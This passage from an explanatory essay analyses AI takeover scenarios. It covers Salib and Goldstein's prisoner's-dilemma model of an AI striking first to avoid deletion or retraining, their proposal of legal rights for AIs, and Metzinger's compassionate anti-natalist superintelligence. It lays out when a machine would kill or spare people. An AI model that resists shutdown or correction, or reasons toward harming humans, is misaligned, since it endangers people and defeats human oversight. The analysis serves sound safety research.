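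That condition is hard to meet. Farming uses about 0.6 hectares of land per person, which receives roughly a megawatt of sunlight. Ordinary solar panels covering the same area would generate about 200 kilowatts, so a person would have to be worth more to the machine than 200 kilowatts of electricity. Making food in factories might greatly reduce that figure, but the machine would have to want to build the factories.

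### Striking first

An AI might attack people because it expects them to shut it down or change its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a simple game. They focus mainly on AIs of "moderate power", which are roughly as capable as humans and could do enormous damage, but can't be sure of winning.

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent, so the company has a strong reason to replace it. The system has an equally strong reason to resist. Half-measures would be dangerous for both sides, since an AI that killed only the company's chief executive would soon face everyone else. Each side therefore plans to disable the other permanently. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

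| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

Giving the AI a right not to be deleted is also unreliable. Obedience would be worthwhile for the AI only if people left it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would want to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but if a one-sided attack were slightly more destructive and left only 3,999, no division would work. The AI would also doubt that people would keep their promise, because doing so would cost them money.

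Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies do. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. A contract not to exterminate each other would be worthless, since no court would survive to enforce it, but courts could enforce small contracts. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than either could get by attacking.

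The calculation assumes that trade will last long enough for its gains to exceed the 5,000 from attacking. If there is a chance q that trading ends after each exchange, the expected total from trade is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.0006. If q is 0.001, the expected total is 3,000, even with no limit on the number of trades. Salib and Goldstein say that peace will take more trades to pay off if the players value later gains less, but in cases like this it never does. The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, though it may grow as trade makes the other side richer.

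Even when both sides can trade, peace isn't guaranteed. Each does best by matching what the other does, so an AI that expected an attack would still strike first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal peaceful intentions.

They acknowledge that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from human work. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way". They argue that very few AIs would be this powerful, and that even many superintelligences would not be. A machine might still fear that people who were losing a war would destroy resources it wanted. Suppose it has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1 per cent of everything. It can expect about 99.8 per cent by fighting, so it should prefer any lasting peace in which it gives up less than 0.2 per cent. That 0.2 per cent is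 two million times the billionth it might give up by sparing people.

The word "lasting" matters because of the commitment problem that also leads human states to war. An AI with property could buy computing power and weapons until it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the fight would begin at once, so rights could at worst delay it. They add that the law could withdraw rights from an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. But they concede that people might have won the earlier fight and would certainly lose the later one. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack while they still could, and the AI would know they had that reason.

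### Killing out of compassion

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) describes a superintelligence that is kind, respects human values, and understands ethics better than any philosopher. It is neither indifferent to people nor afraid of them. After studying how conscious creatures live, it concludes that they suffer far more than they realise, and that relieving suffering is more urgent than creating happiness. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It therefore decides that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

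People would reject this conclusion, which the machine explains by what Metzinger calls an "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on living even when it isn't in their interest. The machine has no such bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. It has nothing to gain from our extinction, so its motive would not be self-interest.

Metzinger says the scenario is a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and gives it no probability. Its claim about how much creatures suffer might be false, or the machine might make it false by helping people change their brains. The scenario doesn't require objective moral truths, because the machine only tries to make people's existing values consistent. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the machine as an AI that people build to help them deliberate about ethics. Such an adviser could present its conclusion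 and let people decide.

Mass killing does not follow directly from the machine's conclusion. Metzinger notes that anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to have children, generally don't call for killing people who are already alive. His machine might only try to persuade everyone to stop reproducing. To justify killing, it would also have to believe that preventing future suffering outweighs the wishes and rights of everyone now living. Metzinger predicts that humans would immediately declare war on such a machine, which might force it to choose between giving up its plan and fighting them.

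The thought experiment also shows why a little concern for people might not save us. Metzinger's machine cares about people a great deal, but it places a negative value on their continued existence. In the formula for sparing people, v would be below zero, so the machine would prefer a world without people even if it gave up nothing by sparing them.

### What each outcome depends on

All the outcomes in the table assume that the machine is powerful enough to kill a large part of humanity, but their other conditions differ.

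| Outcome | What the machine would have to want | What its situation would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| It kills people for resources or as a side effect | Something that more resources always help with, and nothing for people's sake | It gains more from Earth than it spends on taking it |
| It kills people to remove a threat | Almost anything that people could obstruct | People can still hurt it or build a rival, and guarding them is harder than killing them |
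| People die in a race or war between AIs | To beat its rivals more than to protect people | Several AIs compete and can't reach an agreement |
| It spares people out of slight concern | The survival of actual people, not of something like them | It is secure, patient and under little pressure from rivals |
| It spares people for trade | Anything that people can help to provide | People produce more for it than it could make from what they use |
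| It keeps the peace in return for legal rights | Anything it can pursue through trade | War would be costly for it, and each side expects the other to keep its contracts |
| It ends humanity on principle | An end to suffering, even against people's wishes | It finds no gentler way to reduce suffering enough |
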